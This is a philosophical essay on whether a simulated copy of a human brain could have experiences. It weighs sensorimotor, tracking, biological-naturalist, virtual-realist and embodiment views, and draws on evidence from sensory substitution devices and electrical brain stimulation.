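If the rules matter more than the nerves, people should be able to get something like sight through another sense. Paul Bach-y-Rita began the research on this, which Wheeler (2015) describes in *Extended Consciousness*. Blind volunteers wore a camera on the head or shoulder, and an array of vibrators passed information from its images to the skin of the back, abdomen or thigh. After brief practice, volunteers who controlled the camera, directly or by moving their bodies, could reliably judge the number, relative size and position of objects at a distance. They could also reach out and pick things up. Some could tell that an object was looming towards them or that one object was partly hiding another. Users of a version that works on the tongue reported the waterfall illusion, in which still things seem to drift after someone has watched steady movement. Other devices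 turn the camera's image into sound, for instance by giving higher and lower points different pitches.

Some blind users of such devices report phosphenes, spots or flashes of light seen without light entering the eye. It is controversial whether they really see. Wheeler accepts the weaker claim that, after practice, their perception is no longer just touch. We normally use touch to perceive things pressing on the skin, but these users perceive things across the room.

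In 2009, Noë concluded from this that the world itself is part of the machinery of consciousness. The users' experience has changed from touch into something else. Yet, according to Noë, the vibrations still excite the areas of the brain that deal with touch (researchers can check this by stimulating users' brains magnetically), and adults adapt to the device too quickly for their brains to have grown new wiring. He contrasts them with newborn ferrets whose eyes experimenters had connected to the part of the brain normally used for hearing, which then served for sight. He argues that if the experience has changed and the brain hasn't, something outside the brain must make the difference.

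Wheeler rejects the premise that the brain hasn't changed. A network of artificial neurons can start to behave quite differently while its connections stay the same, because a different pattern of activity is running through it. The same could happen in the touch areas of a user's brain. An internalist can then explain the change in experience by the change in brain activity, and can treat the camera like a pair of spectacles, which help the wearer see but aren't part of what does the seeing. This reply seems right, but it shows only that an internalist explanation is available. Wheeler doesn't claim that experience stays in the head. Following the philosopher Susan Hurley, he points out that nobody understands how any physical process, whether in neurons or in cameras, could amount to experience, so neither side starts with an advantage.

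The devices count against the old idea that the nerve carrying a signal determines how the signal feels. They also suggest that people learn to use a new sense by acting. But, as in Prinz's reply to Noë, practice with a camera or a childhood spent handling plates might cause the right experiences without being part of them.

### Moving, or being ready to move

O'Regan and Noë can answer that Ruth's experience consists in exercising the skill now, not in the practice that gave it to her. In a companion paper, *What it is like to see* (2001), they hold that experience consists in the way brain processes enable a give-and-take between the perceiver and the environment, and that those processes don't generate experience by themselves.

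Wheeler asks whether the interaction has to be happening during the experience. If it does, Ruth sees the plate only while she is exploring it, which is hard to believe of someone who sits still and stares. If she only has to be ready to explore it, the theory becomes much more plausible. Noë himself describes a room whose wallpaper repeats one portrait of Marilyn Monroe. A visitor can see only one or two portraits sharply at any moment, yet seems to see a whole wall of them. Noë's explanation is that the visitor has a sense that the others are there to look at. But that sense requires only knowledge of what would happen if one looked, and the physical basis of that knowledge could lie entirely inside the head.

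O'Regan and Noë say that their approach also predicts change blindness, the failure to notice even large changes in a scene. Somebody who can always look again doesn't need a detailed copy of the scene in the head. In *Three experiments to test the sensorimotor theory of vision*, Blackmore (2001) called the theory the best attempt yet to explain visual consciousness without an inner theatre. The wallpaper and the missed changes are good evidence that we keep less detail in our heads than we think, but not that a person must move, or have a body, in order to see.

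The recording used for Ruth's simulation copies a brain that already has the skill. If readiness is enough, the simulation starts out with everything Ruth knows about how plates look from different angles, even with no input. Someone could deny that this simulation sees anything by arguing that being ready to look requires eyes that one can turn. Ruth would meet that requirement even while sitting still, but the simulation would not. However, a fully paralysed person would not meet it either, so the proposal depends on whether experience continues under paralysis.

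The neuroscientist Romain Brette defends a weaker claim, that experience requires activity. His *Notes on consciousness. (XI) Why large language models are not conscious* recalls the television series *Bewitched*, in which a witch twitches her nose and everybody else freezes. When they unfreeze, they haven't noticed anything. If a brain state were enough for an experience, they would have been having the same experience the whole time they were frozen. Brette finds that bizarre and concludes that experiencing is something one does rather than a state one is in. The characters' failure to notice proves little, because a frozen brain can't form memories either. But he is probably right that Ruth's recording, stored on a disk, doesn't experience red. His argument doesn't apply to a running simulation, which is active even without a body, just as a sleeper's brain is active while the body lies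 still.

It is also unclear whether the skill has to be felt. Engineers could train a robot arm with a camera to predict how the plate's image will change as the arm moves, and to use those predictions when it picks up the plate. The image would then mean "round" to the robot in every way that the table captures, but few people would conclude that the robot sees as Ruth does. O'Regan and Noë object to theories that identify consciousness with certain rhythms of brain activity, because similar rhythms occur elsewhere in nature without consciousness. One can object to their own theory in the same way, because a machine might master the rules without any experience. So the theory explains why seeing a plate differs from touching it better than it explains why either is felt.

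### Why anything matters to an organism

The robot arm can tell a plate from a dish, but nothing bad happens to it if it drops both. In an earlier note, Brette observes that a toothache is both information that something is wrong with a tooth and something you want to get rid of. He thinks leading theories of consciousness deal with the information but leave out the badness. To explain the badness, he turns to biologists who describe an organism as a set of processes that keep one another going. An organism can have goals because some changes help it continue and others end it, whereas a stone has no goals and is no worse off if it is split in two.

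On this account, what matters to a creature depends on how its body works now, whereas for Dretske it depended on the creature's ancestors. Swamp-Ruth has no ancestors, but she bleeds when she cuts herself and will starve if she doesn't eat. She has something at stake from the moment she exists, so a defender of the account can accept that her burnt hand hurts.

In *Why is anything conscious?*, Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024) turn the general idea into a formal theory, under the slogan "death grounds meaning". They assume only that the environment can be in different states and that a body can do a limited number of things, not that the world is already divided into objects. Natural selection favours bodies that move towards states in which they survive and away from states in which they fall apart, and they call this attraction and repulsion valence. A single cell that moves towards glucose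 has the simplest kind of valence, although it has no concept of glucose or sweetness.

When an animal learns, many different rules of behaviour fit what has worked for it so far. If it has been sick after eating red berries, for example, "avoid red berries" fits, and so does "avoid red berries and stay in the hollow tree when it rains". Bennett and colleagues prove that, within their formal system, the animal adapts fastest if it picks the weakest rule that fits, meaning the one that leaves the most options open.

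They then prove something similar about categories that an animal can't revise. Say there are 8 ways of carrying on that would keep an animal alive, and a fixed category rules out 4 of them. They measure the cost of the category as

log₂(ways that would keep it alive) − log₂(those still open to it),

which is log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 3 − 2 = 1 bit. A fixed category has a cost whenever it excludes an option that the animal could have survived. The distinction between surviving and not surviving never does this. They conclude that the best learners start from good and bad, and build up everything else, including red, from there.

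A body made of many cells has many attractions and repulsions at once, and Bennett and colleagues call the whole pattern a tapestry of valence. Hunger and thirst may be equally strong and still differ, because their patterns differ.

Bennett and colleagues hold that experience requires a first-order self, which is an internal marker for the changes an organism causes, and that there is something it is like to be any organism that has one. A fly needs this marker because, when the image on its eye shifts, it has to tell whether it turned or something else moved. By this standard a housefly has experiences, but a nematode worm does not, because it lacks the marker even though it can learn. Reporting an experience also requires a model of how one appears to others. A raven seems to use such a model when it pretends to hide food in front of a rival and later moves the food somewhere else.

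The theorems are about learning. They explain why a creature that has to survive would sort the world into good and bad, but such a creature would gain the same advantage whether or not anything felt good or bad to it. Bennett and colleagues call attraction and repulsion "qualitative" and later use the same word for what an experience is like, which makes it easy to miss the difference between sorting and feeling. They make only a conditional claim about qualia, that if qualia are tapestries of valence, then an organism that has a first-order self and processes information in this way has qualia. Their argument against zombies depends on the same condition. They reason that a human without qualia would be less efficient than a conscious one, and so wouldn't behave exactly like a human. That follows only if removing the feeling also removes some of the processing, and people who think zombies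 are possible deny that it does.

They also seem unsure where experience begins. They write that all living systems experience the world in a basic way, but deny that there is anything it is like to be a nematode.

A robot vacuum cleaner could have the marker too, if its program took the turning of its own wheels into account when interpreting its camera images. Bennett and colleagues can reply that the vacuum cleaner isn't a self-organising system and has no valence. But then the marker isn't enough for experience, and their example of the single cell shows that they don't think valence is enough either. They still need to explain why the two together should produce a feeling when neither does alone.

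Starting from survival is appealing partly because the word "matters" is ambiguous. Drought is bad for a tree, but that leaves open whether it is bad from the tree's own point of view. Even in Ruth's case, what she needs to survive differs from what she feels. Her body keeps the acidity of her blood within narrow limits, and she would die if it stopped, but she feels nothing of this. She does wince at a slightly flat note on the radio, which has no bearing on her survival. A defender could say that having a life to lose makes experience possible in general, without determining which processes a creature feels. That may be true, but it needs a separate argument.

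### The fly and the swatter

Dan Bruiger is more open about the gap. In *How the Brain Makes Up the Mind* (2018), he says an organism gives its internal signals meaning much as a mathematician does by writing "let x stand for" something. This is more than an empty convention because the organism has to survive. He imagines a person sealed in a windowless chamber who receives streams of numbers and has a set of unexplained controls. Some combinations of numbers and controls end the game. The person learns by trial and error what works, builds a theory of what might be outside, and finally turns the theory into a picture, which comes to seem like a real world. The person is in a similar position to the engineers with their scrambled cables, except that a mistake can be fatal.

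To a fly, a descending swatter means "get out of the way". Bruiger grants that the fly can act on this meaning without feeling anything, and that judging what is significant doesn't have to be conscious. So by his own account, having something at stake gives signals a meaning but doesn't make that meaning felt.

He thinks that feeling arises with an executive part of the brain that plans ahead and handles situations that have no fixed response. When Ruth touches a hot pan, a reflex pulls her hand away. The pain that lingers makes her protect the hand while it heals and be more careful with pans. This is a plausible account of what lasting pain is for, but a program could also keep a damaged robot arm out of use for a week and plan its work around the damage.

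Bruiger puts himself in the system's place and asks how he would do its job. He says this doesn't put a little person inside the brain, because the only person involved is the investigator. But anyone who imagines being in the chamber imagines a conscious occupant who could already see and feel before the door closed. The exercise shows how a conscious being might use the signals, but it can't show that using them makes anything conscious.

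His treatment of colour has a similar weakness. He suggests that the brain's pairing of green with leaves may be as arbitrary as the pairing of a word with its meaning, and that green has come to seem right because it has long been associated with foliage. He also concludes that an inverted spectrum is impossible, because evolutionary history ties each colour experience to the things it stands for. But if the original pairing was arbitrary, it is hard to see why another species couldn't have evolved the opposite one.

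### Whether only living things can feel

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. The view doesn't require life to be carbon-based or appeal to a special life force. Seth wants to give reasons to doubt that AI systems could be conscious, but not to prove that a conscious artefact is impossible. He thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

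One of Seth's reasons is that digital computation leaves out features that brains may depend on. In the standard theory of computation, only the order of the steps matters, not how long they take, while brains may depend on fine timing. They may also depend on continuous electrical fields and on chemicals that diffuse freely between cells. Some biological functions, such as digestion and metabolism, require particular materials. Seth's essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, which won a Berggruen Prize in 2025, claims that consciousness is "more likely a property of life than of computation". O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* quotes this claim and also relays the example that some neurons interact with the body's metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to simulate metabolism as well.

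The engineers could add that to Ruth's simulation, and could calculate the timing of every simulated neuron relative to the others. A functionalist would then say that nothing relevant is missing. The idea of stake gives the critic a new reply. When the simulated neurons run short of simulated glucose, the computer has as much electricity as before, and nothing that keeps the machine going is in danger. The robot is a slightly better candidate, because its battery really can run down. But the engineers can recharge it and start the program again from the recording, so it has less to lose than Ruth does. (Whether a virtual body could have needs that count is a further question.)

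In published replies to Seth, commentators question what is special about life. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, considers the view indispensable for a balanced science of AI consciousness, but objects that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. The preprint *Diverse Intelligence* cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and unexpected abilities in very simple systems. It concludes that we are very unlikely to find convincing limits on what conscious things can be made of.

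Kleiner's objection is serious. If consciousness requires a property such as fine timing or self-maintenance, a machine that isn't alive might have that property, and it would be misleading to say that life is what matters. If no such property is the important one, it is unclear what life contributes. Every conscious thing we know of is alive, but it is also carbon-based, and Seth doesn't think carbon is essential. He also allows that some living things may not be conscious, so being alive may not be enough. His view therefore makes life a necessary condition at most, and he still has to explain what turns a living thing's needs into feelings.

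### Situated without being alive

In *What is it Like to Be a Bot*, Schmidt, Culbertson and colleagues (2021) keep a role for a system's situation but drop the requirement that the system be alive, and they present their theory as a path to conscious machines. They propose that a conscious system has an internal model of the world that is simulated, situated and structurally coherent. "Simulated" means that the system generates the model from within, "situated" means that every element is defined by its relations to other elements, and "structurally coherent" means that the model captures enough about reality for the system to deal with its environment.

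Their use of "situated" is unusual, because the relations it refers to hold within the model. The environment enters the theory through structural coherence, which they suggest measuring by the error between the model's predictions and sensory input. The model has to be a stable and useful guide to the world, but not an exact copy of it, and the theory doesn't require that a wrong prediction could kill the system.

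Ruth's robot could therefore have all three features. With no input, the simulation would still have a self-generated model with the right internal relations, and the model would start out as accurate as Ruth's own. After that, no incoming signals would correct the model, and Schmidt and colleagues don't say how long a model can go without correction and stay coherent enough.

They call qualia the computational units of the model and expect the arrangement of these units to account for what an experience is like. This is a hypothesis, and they report no experiments of their own. They predict that such a system would behave flexibly when conditions change or a task is new. A robot that coped well in an unfamiliar kitchen would confirm that prediction, but its success would give us little reason to think that it experienced the kitchen.

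## Whether a virtual body and world are enough

If Ruth's simulation needs a body and a kitchen before its states can mean anything, the engineers can program both. The simulation can then hold a virtual tomato in virtual fingers, and burn them on a virtual pan. Anyone who thinks experience needs surroundings has to say whether these surroundings count. If they do, the need for surroundings is no longer an objection to simulated minds, because a bigger simulation would meet it. Anyone who says they don't count has to explain what a real tomato gives a mind that a simulated one can't.

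Suppose the engineers leave Ruth's brain in her head and connect her optic nerve to the program that runs the virtual kitchen, where she sees a tomato. Hardly anyone would deny that she has an experience of red, so a virtual tomato doesn't by itself prevent one. But Ruth also has a living body and a lifetime of seeing real tomatoes. The example leaves open whether a virtual body can replace the living one, and whether a scan copies what that lifetime contributed.

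### Tomatoes made of bits

Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, argues that someone who has always lived in a simulated world has mostly true beliefs about it, although people tend to assume that such a person is massively deluded. If physicists found a level of bits underneath electrons and quarks, we would conclude that tables ultimately consist of bits, not that there are no tables. Tables would also still exist if somebody outside space and time had created our world, or if our minds lay outside it and interacted with it, as Descartes more or less believed. These three suppositions, together with the supposition that the creators designed the bits to simulate a world, describe a person whose mind has always been connected to a computer simulation. Such a person is right when she says that there is a tomato on the table, because her word "tomato" has only ever referred to things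 made of bits.

For Chalmers, a virtual tomato is a digital object, a pattern of bits inside a computer that has real effects there. He doesn't claim that it is a tomato in our sense of the word. Virtual germs really cause virtual disease, because some states of the computer cause others. His 2022 book *Reality+* applies the idea to virtual reality in general. In Futures Podcast's *Virtual Reality is Genuine Reality w/ David Chalmers*, he contrasts this view with the common attitude that virtual reality is a kind of hallucination.

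Juul objects in *Virtual Reality* that virtual things lack the functions and complexity of their ordinary counterparts. A virtual tomato, for example, has no seeds unless somebody programmed them. But a simulated person could still track a seedless tomato and pick it up, and the program could let the tomato feed the virtual body. Chalmers considers a world in which the computer represents the shapes, positions and colours of large objects but no atoms. He thinks its inhabitants would be wrong about physics but right about large objects such as furniture.

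Beisbart (2019) argues in *Virtual Realism* that anyone who accepts Chalmers's position should also accept that the simulated galaxies in scientists' computers are real objects. That seems harmless, since a real digital object needn't be a galaxy. But this realism settles little about minds, because a simulated Ruth could also be a real digital object without feeling anything.

Chalmers thinks that a word like "hair" refers to virtual hair when a lifelong inhabitant of a simulation uses it, but that "friend", "action" and "experience" mean the same in every world. So a virtual tomato can do everything the inhabitants need from a tomato without being one, but a virtual pain hurts only if it is a real pain. His essay stays neutral on whether computation is enough for consciousness. *Reality+* has a chapter on that question, which, according to Farsight's *On Consciousness in Silicon Systems*,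 discusses a *Star Trek* trial about the android Data.

In the essay, Chalmers adds that a simulated world counts as somebody's reality only if the objects in it cause that person's experiences in the right way. If nobody has such a connection to it, he says, it is simply a simulation. So the claim that Ruth's simulation lives in a real world of bits can't be used to show that it has experiences, because on this account the virtual kitchen is a world only if someone in it already has experiences.

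A tracking theorist doesn't need that argument. Her theory requires only that the simulation's state S regularly occurs when the computer's memory holds data for a red tomato in the simulation's virtual line of sight, and that S helps the simulation deal with the tomato. Both conditions can be met even if the tomato is a pattern of voltages, whatever we call that pattern. So if content comes from tracking and use, the virtual kitchen is enough to give S content.

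### What a virtual tomato would look like

It is harder to say which experience the virtual tomato would give. Dretske and Tye hold that redness is a way of reflecting light, and that what it is like to see the tomato depends on that property. But a virtual tomato reflects no light. The program stores numbers for its colour and uses them to compute the signals in the simulated optic nerve. A mind that had grown up in the virtual kitchen would therefore track a property of stored numbers, and its experience should differ from Ruth's even if every signal inside the two systems matched. The same goes for shape, because the bits that encode a round tomato aren't arranged in a circle. Nobody knows what it would be like to experience a property of stored numbers.

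The tracking theorist could say that real and virtual redness share a more abstract property, such as producing certain signals in an observer. The two minds would then have the same experience. But like the attempt to group surfaces by their effects on the eye, this reply seems to explain the experience by what happens inside the perceiver.

Chalmers avoids the problem by reversing the order of explanation. He suggests that words for shape and position pick out whatever outside us is responsible for our spatial experiences, as colour words pick out whatever is responsible for our colour experiences. In *The Virtual as the Digital*, he calls this position spatial functionalism and defends it against critics. On this view, the virtual tomato counts as round in its world because it causes experiences of roundness. For Dretske and Tye, the outside property determines what the experience is like.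 So someone who thinks that experience gets its content from the world can't simply borrow Chalmers's case that virtual worlds are real, because it takes experience for granted and uses it to decide what counts as round or red.

O'Regan and Noë's theory fits the virtual kitchen much better. The rule relating the image of a plate to the height of Ruth's head is geometric, and the program can follow it exactly. When the simulation raises its virtual head, the image of the round plate gets taller, just as it would for Ruth. If the look of a shape consists in such rules, the virtual plate should look like a real one.

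But why should it matter that the kitchen responds to movement? Suppose the engineers record every signal the kitchen sends to the simulation during one minute, then start a second copy from the same state and play it the recording. If the program is deterministic, the second copy will make the same movements at the same times, so the recording will always fit. Both copies go through the same states. The only difference is that if the second copy had turned its head some other way, the signals would not have changed. Someone who thinks the second copy also sees the plate has accepted that the kitchen is only a source of signals. Denying that it sees the plate makes experience depend on what would have happened outside the brain, which is harder to accept than making it depend on what the brain's own parts would have done.

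### The temperature of the room

Abram Demski, in *Questioning Computationalism*, reports an argument from his collaborator Sahil that virtual surroundings leave out something important. In the thought experiment, you are lying in bed, adjusting the blankets and the window to stay comfortable. Without your noticing, an alien intelligence scans you and the room and starts a perfect simulation of both, in which the simulated you goes on adjusting simulated blankets. If the computer running the simulation overheats, the simulated you will stop existing. But when the simulated you thinks about temperature, it thinks about the simulated temperature, so nothing it does to stay comfortable protects the computer it depends on.

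Sahil concludes that simulation removes a connection between a mind and its material that a living thing needs to look after itself. According to Demski, Daniel Dennett made a related point late in life, comparing a computer chip to a communist economy, where every transistor gets power regardless of how useful it has been, and a brain to a capitalist one, where neurons have to work for their food. Demski doubts that this is literally true, because neurons get a baseline supply anyway, and points out that programmers can simulate competition.

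Demski replies to the temperature argument that you can just tell the simulation that it is one. It would then have one idea of its virtual head's temperature, which it would use to set the virtual heating, and another of the processor's temperature, which it would use if someone asked what kind of room the computer should be in. Sahil accepts that a simulated person could come to care for the machine in this way, but expects it to be harder than Demski does.

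Telling the simulation what it is also creates a problem, because it then no longer matches the original person, who didn't believe they were a simulation. The same problem arises when surgeons replace Ruth's neurons with chips. If nobody tells her, she may walk into an MRI scanner that wrecks them, but telling her changes the states her brain goes through. This is only a small problem for Chalmers's argument. He can compare a Ruth who knows she has chips with a Ruth who has neurons but has been falsely told they are chips, since their brains could still have the same organisation.

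Demski's reply answers a worry about self-care, but it doesn't settle whether the simulation would have experiences. Telling the simulation that its processor is at 90°C gives it a belief about heat but doesn't make it feel hot. In a dialogue that Demski wrote to illustrate the disagreement, the speaker for Sahil's side notes that people born without pain often die before adulthood, even though others presumably warn them about dangers such as hot stoves. Engineers could connect a thermometer on the processor to the simulated skin, so that the simulation sweats when the chips get hot. Sahil would say that the sensor passes on information without making the simulation care about it. Demski answers that reinforcement learning, which trains a system with rewards, already uses one channel for observations and another that shapes what the system pursues, but neither he nor Sahil gives a reason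 to think that the simulation would or wouldn't feel hot.

One reader objected that simulated temperature does everything for the simulated you that real temperature does for you. If it falls too low, the simulated cells die, so the reader concluded that the simulated you has a drive to survive and feels the cold. The reader seems right about the drive, but the conclusion about feeling the cold follows only if functionalism is true.

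A mind can have experiences without keeping track of what its life depends on, just as Ruth has experiences without keeping track of the acidity of her blood. Sahil can answer that her body as a whole is still working to keep her alive, whereas no part of the simulated person is working to keep the computer running. That is a better argument, but it is the argument from having something at stake, and it no longer involves temperature.

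### A vat that turns into a body

Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, ask what the vat would have to do, which philosophers who use the thought experiment usually say little about. It would need fluid to float the brain and carry away waste. It would also need a blood supply that responds to each region of the brain separately, because busy neurons need more blood. Even a brief shortfall has effects, such as the dizziness of standing up too fast. An outside operator could not manage the supply by following a schedule, because the brain's needs at any instant depend on activity it generates itself. The brain would therefore have to help control the pump and the oxygen, much as it now helps control the heart and lungs.

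The vat also has to supply the brain's sensory signals. Each fibre of the optic nerve has to carry the right signal, and the signals have to change as soon as the brain sends a command to move the eyes. There are far too many possible series of movements to store a response to each one in advance. Every signal also disturbs the brain's chemistry, and the vat has to correct the disturbance. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that the brain would have to control its own sense organs and limbs, and that these would have to be "real (synthetic, not virtual)". The vat would then be a body, meaning a self-sustaining system that controls its own contact with the world. It needn't be made of flesh, as long as its functional organisation is enough like ours.

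They conclude that if nobody can detach a working brain from something that functions as a body, neuroscience can't explain why a creature is conscious by looking at neurons alone. They acknowledge that the same brain state could still always come with the same experience. They also consider Block's example of a brain that comes together by chance, with no body, in the same state as yours. They see no reason to think it would experience anything, and compare it to a disembodied stomach that goes through the usual motions without digesting. The comparison suits seeing better than it suits a headache, because seeing needs something to see.

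The argument applies only partly to Ruth's simulation. Living neurons die without oxygen, but a program can keep running as long as the computer has power, so a simulated brain doesn't need a vat. But if a faithful simulation has to include the neurons' metabolism, the engineers must either simulate the blood as well or hold its oxygen and glucose at fixed levels, which no living body does. So even with no sensory input, a faithful enough simulation of Ruth's brain would probably include part of a virtual body.

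The reasons for insisting on real sense organs don't apply to a simulated brain, though. A living brain runs at its own speed, so a virtual kitchen would have to respond to each eye movement within milliseconds. But engineers can pause a simulated brain until the kitchen program catches up, and the brain won't register the delay. If organisation is all that matters, a virtual body might be enough. It still falls short of being self-sustaining, because the virtual heart doesn't power the computer.

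Thompson and Cosmelli distinguish whether a creature is conscious at all from the content of its particular conscious states, which is close to the distinction between the existence question and the character question. They point out that experiments matching brain activity to what someone sees use subjects who are already awake and aware. Being conscious at all seems to depend on structures deep in the brain that also regulate the body. This is good evidence that bodily regulation matters to consciousness in animals like us, but it doesn't show that regulation is part of what experience is. *Embodiment, Consciousness, and Neurophenomenology* objects that studying bodily processes makes no progress on the hard problem of explaining why any physical process comes with experience. That seems right, though studying neurons hasn't solved the problem either.

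### Whether a copy inherits its original's past

The simulation starts from a recording of a brain with a history, and whether that history counts as the simulated mind's own affects which of its beliefs are true. Chalmers compares two people. One lived an ordinary life until yesterday, when somebody secretly connected her to a simulation of a casino in Las Vegas. She wrongly believes she is in Las Vegas, because her idea of the city comes from the real one, but her beliefs about her childhood are still true. The other person came into existence a moment ago, with a full set of memories, in an equally new simulated world. Chalmers thinks that her beliefs about the present are true and her beliefs about the past are false.

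Ruth's simulation resembles both people. It is new, but it remembers tomatoes because Ruth ate some and the scanner recorded the traces they left. Chalmers treats the two people differently because a real past determines what the casino visitor's thoughts refer to, and the other person has no such past. By that reasoning, the simulation is like the casino visitor. When it looks at the virtual tomato and thinks "tomato", it means the kind that grows on plants, so it is mistaken.

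Chalmers is discussing thoughts, but Dretske's theory extends the question to experience. On that theory, Swampman has no experiences because its resemblance to Davidson is an accident. The simulation's resemblance to Ruth is not an accident, since state S is in the computer because it was in Ruth, and it was in Ruth because it had helped her ancestors find fruit. Copying can preserve meaning even when the copier doesn't understand it. If a clerk who can't read Greek photocopies a Greek dinner invitation, a guest can still learn from the copy when to arrive. But a perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery. Functions seem more like the invitation's meaning, since Ruth got hers through a long series of copies. However, scanning differs from that earlier copying, because natural selection favoured the copying of genes partly because of what S did, and it never favoured scanning.

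If the simulation does inherit Ruth's functions, the theory implies that it could have experiences even with no input, which is surprising for a theory that ties experience to the outside world. A fuel gauge on a mechanic's shelf arguably still has the function of showing how much fuel is in a tank, and S would likewise still have the function of indicating red in an isolated simulation. As long as S was also available to something that counts as thought, the simulation would have an experience of red. The theory also implies that if a random number generator happened to produce the same program, that program would have no experiences, even if it ran on an identical computer.

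If the simulation doesn't inherit its functions from Ruth, it has to acquire them. S might acquire the function of indicating red after some weeks in the robot, and the function of indicating virtual red after some weeks in the virtual kitchen. Until then, the simulation would talk and cook like Ruth without feeling anything.

Accounts based on present use avoid these results because, on these accounts, a program's origin doesn't matter. In the virtual kitchen, S tracks something and guides the virtual hand from the first moment. With no input, S tracks nothing, and what it would track depends on what the engineers connect it to, as with Pautz's brain in a vat. The program would process a camera's signal much better than a microphone's, because Ruth's visual system is built to detect edges and surfaces. This may be enough to make S a visual state, but it does little to make S a state of red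 rather than green.

To be believable, an account based on present use also has to count recent use. If someone cut Ruth's optic nerve while she was looking at the tomato, her experience would presumably last as long as the activity in her brain did, even though that activity no longer tracked anything. But the scanner recorded Ruth's brain while it was using S to look at a tomato. Unless scanning somehow cancels that use, the simulation with no input could experience a moment of red at the start of its run on this account too. Whether a theory allows the isolated copy that moment therefore depends less on how long a history the theory requires than on whether the original's history counts as the copy's.

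### What researchers have built so far

Brain emulation researchers also care about bodies because a body can help them test a model of a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two ways to check such a model. Researchers can compare its activity with recordings that they didn't use to build it, or they can connect the model to a simulated or robotic body, let sensory input drive it, and compare its behaviour with the original animal's. Any mismatch points to something missing from the model. The connection has to carry more than sights, sounds and movements, because hormones and other signalling molecules also pass between brain and body.

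Researchers have modelled small animals most completely. Models of the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which follow its wiring diagram and control a body, reproduce particular behaviours. Models of the whole fruit-fly brain reproduce the known dynamics of some of its circuits. Trial simulations have also approached the scale of a human brain, but with much simplified neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, most models leave out the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, and connecting models to interactive bodies is not yet standard practice. Existing virtual bodies therefore lack much of the chemical exchange that Thompson and Cosmelli consider essential.

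We wouldn't learn much about experience even from a more accurate simulation of a worm. On Bennett and colleagues' theory, nematodes have no experience for even a perfect emulation to reproduce. A fly would be a better candidate, but a simulated fly would pass the behavioural test if it dodged a simulated swatter, whether or not it felt anything.

### Verdicts on the three set-ups

Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, discuss panpsychism, which separates the mind from its surroundings especially sharply. Panpsychists hold that experience, or something it is made from, is a basic feature of matter, like mass or charge. Summers and Arvan add that brains seem to work partly with continuously varying quantities, which a digital computer only encodes. For example, the mercury in a thermometer expands, while a digital model of the thermometer computes a number.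 If panpsychism is true, they argue, digital people might have no experiences, or only incoherent ones. Ruth's living brain would then see red in the virtual kitchen, while her simulation might see nothing when it looked at a real tomato through the robot's cameras.

Each table entry gives the answer to the existence question and then, unless that answer is simply no, the answer to the character question. Many entries are inferences from a theory's general claims, because few of its supporters have discussed a case like Ruth's.

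| View | No input | Virtual kitchen | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brain's computation is enough | Yes, if the recorded state suffices; red at the start | Yes; red | Yes; red |
| The right computation is enough, but includes the body and surroundings | Probably not | Yes, if the computer really carries out the causal relations; red | Yes; red |
| A simulation only describes a mind | No | No | No |
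| Integrated information theory, for an ordinary computer | Not as a whole; nothing like Ruth's red | The same | The same |
| Both the process and its material matter (Özkural) | Probably; unlike Ruth's | Probably; unlike Ruth's | Probably; unlike Ruth's |
| Panpsychism, as Summers and Arvan apply it | Perhaps not; incoherent if anything | The same | The same |
| Tracking, with functions that a copy inherits | Yes, if thought has access to the state; red | Yes, on the same condition; red, wrongly attributed to a digital object | Yes, on the same condition; red |
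| Tracking, with functions that a copy must earn | No | Not at first; later, virtual red, whatever that is like | Not at first; later, red |
| Tracking and present use | Not for long, if at all; perhaps red at the start | Yes; red, if use matters more than what is tracked | Yes; red |
| Sensorimotor skill (O'Regan and Noë) | Left open; red only if readiness to act is enough | Yes, if the simulation has cognitive access; red | Yes, on the same condition; red |
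| A living or self-sustaining body is necessary | No | No, unless virtual needs count; character left open | No, unless it sustains itself; character left open |

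## Evidence from stimulating the brain

Nobody can yet simulate Ruth's brain with no input, but surgeons and neuroscientists can stimulate a living person's nervous system with a current, a magnetic pulse or a laser, and ask what the person experiences. If a current can make someone see red in a room with nothing red in it, then seeing red doesn't require a red thing to be present at that moment. It is harder to find out whether the person must have encountered red things in the past.

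### Music without a radio

Between 1928 and 1947, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleagues electrically stimulated the brains of more than 400 people during operations for epilepsy. They wanted to avoid damaging the areas that each patient needed for movement and sensation, so they used the current to find them. The patients could stay awake because the brain has no pain receptors, and they couldn't feel the current. When it reached the visual cortex, at the back of the head, one patient reported a star coming down towards their nose. Another, stimulated in the temporal lobe at the side of the head, heard music and was sure there was a radio in the operating theatre.

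Penfield (1963) called episodes like the music "experiential responses", and he could produce them only by stimulating a certain part of the temporal cortex. Some were fragments, while others included the sights, sounds and emotions of a whole stretch of time. Patients usually recognised them as coming from the past, and most were confident of this, although witnesses couldn't always confirm it. W. W. Norton's *STIMULATION OF THE CONSCIOUS HUMAN BRAIN* also describes what Penfield called interpretive responses, in which everything suddenly seemed familiar, alien or absurd, or the patient felt dread or elation.

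Internalists cite these cases because the experience occurred without its usual object. Dreams also show that this can happen, but a surgeon can choose where and when to stimulate the brain, which makes it much clearer that the brain activity caused the experience. The cases provide less evidence about what makes a system conscious, since Penfield's patients were already conscious and had heard music for decades.

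A dread that starts with a current is also a possible counterexample to the premise that every experience has content, though Tye could treat it like any other anxious mood. (An operation on one's own brain is admittedly a bad place to test this.)

### Matching the current to the experience

Later researchers recorded what a small area of the brain responded to before stimulating it. In 2008, Dona Murphey and colleagues tested a patient who had an electrode over a colour-sensitive part of the visual cortex. The site responded most to blue and purple, and when they passed a current through the electrode, the patient saw a bluish purple that wasn't there. In 2017, Gerwin Schalk and colleagues reported a similar case, a man with electrodes along the underside of his brain. When they stimulated sites that responded to faces, he saw an illusory face on whatever he was looking at, and when they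 stimulated nearby sites that responded to colour, he saw rainbows.

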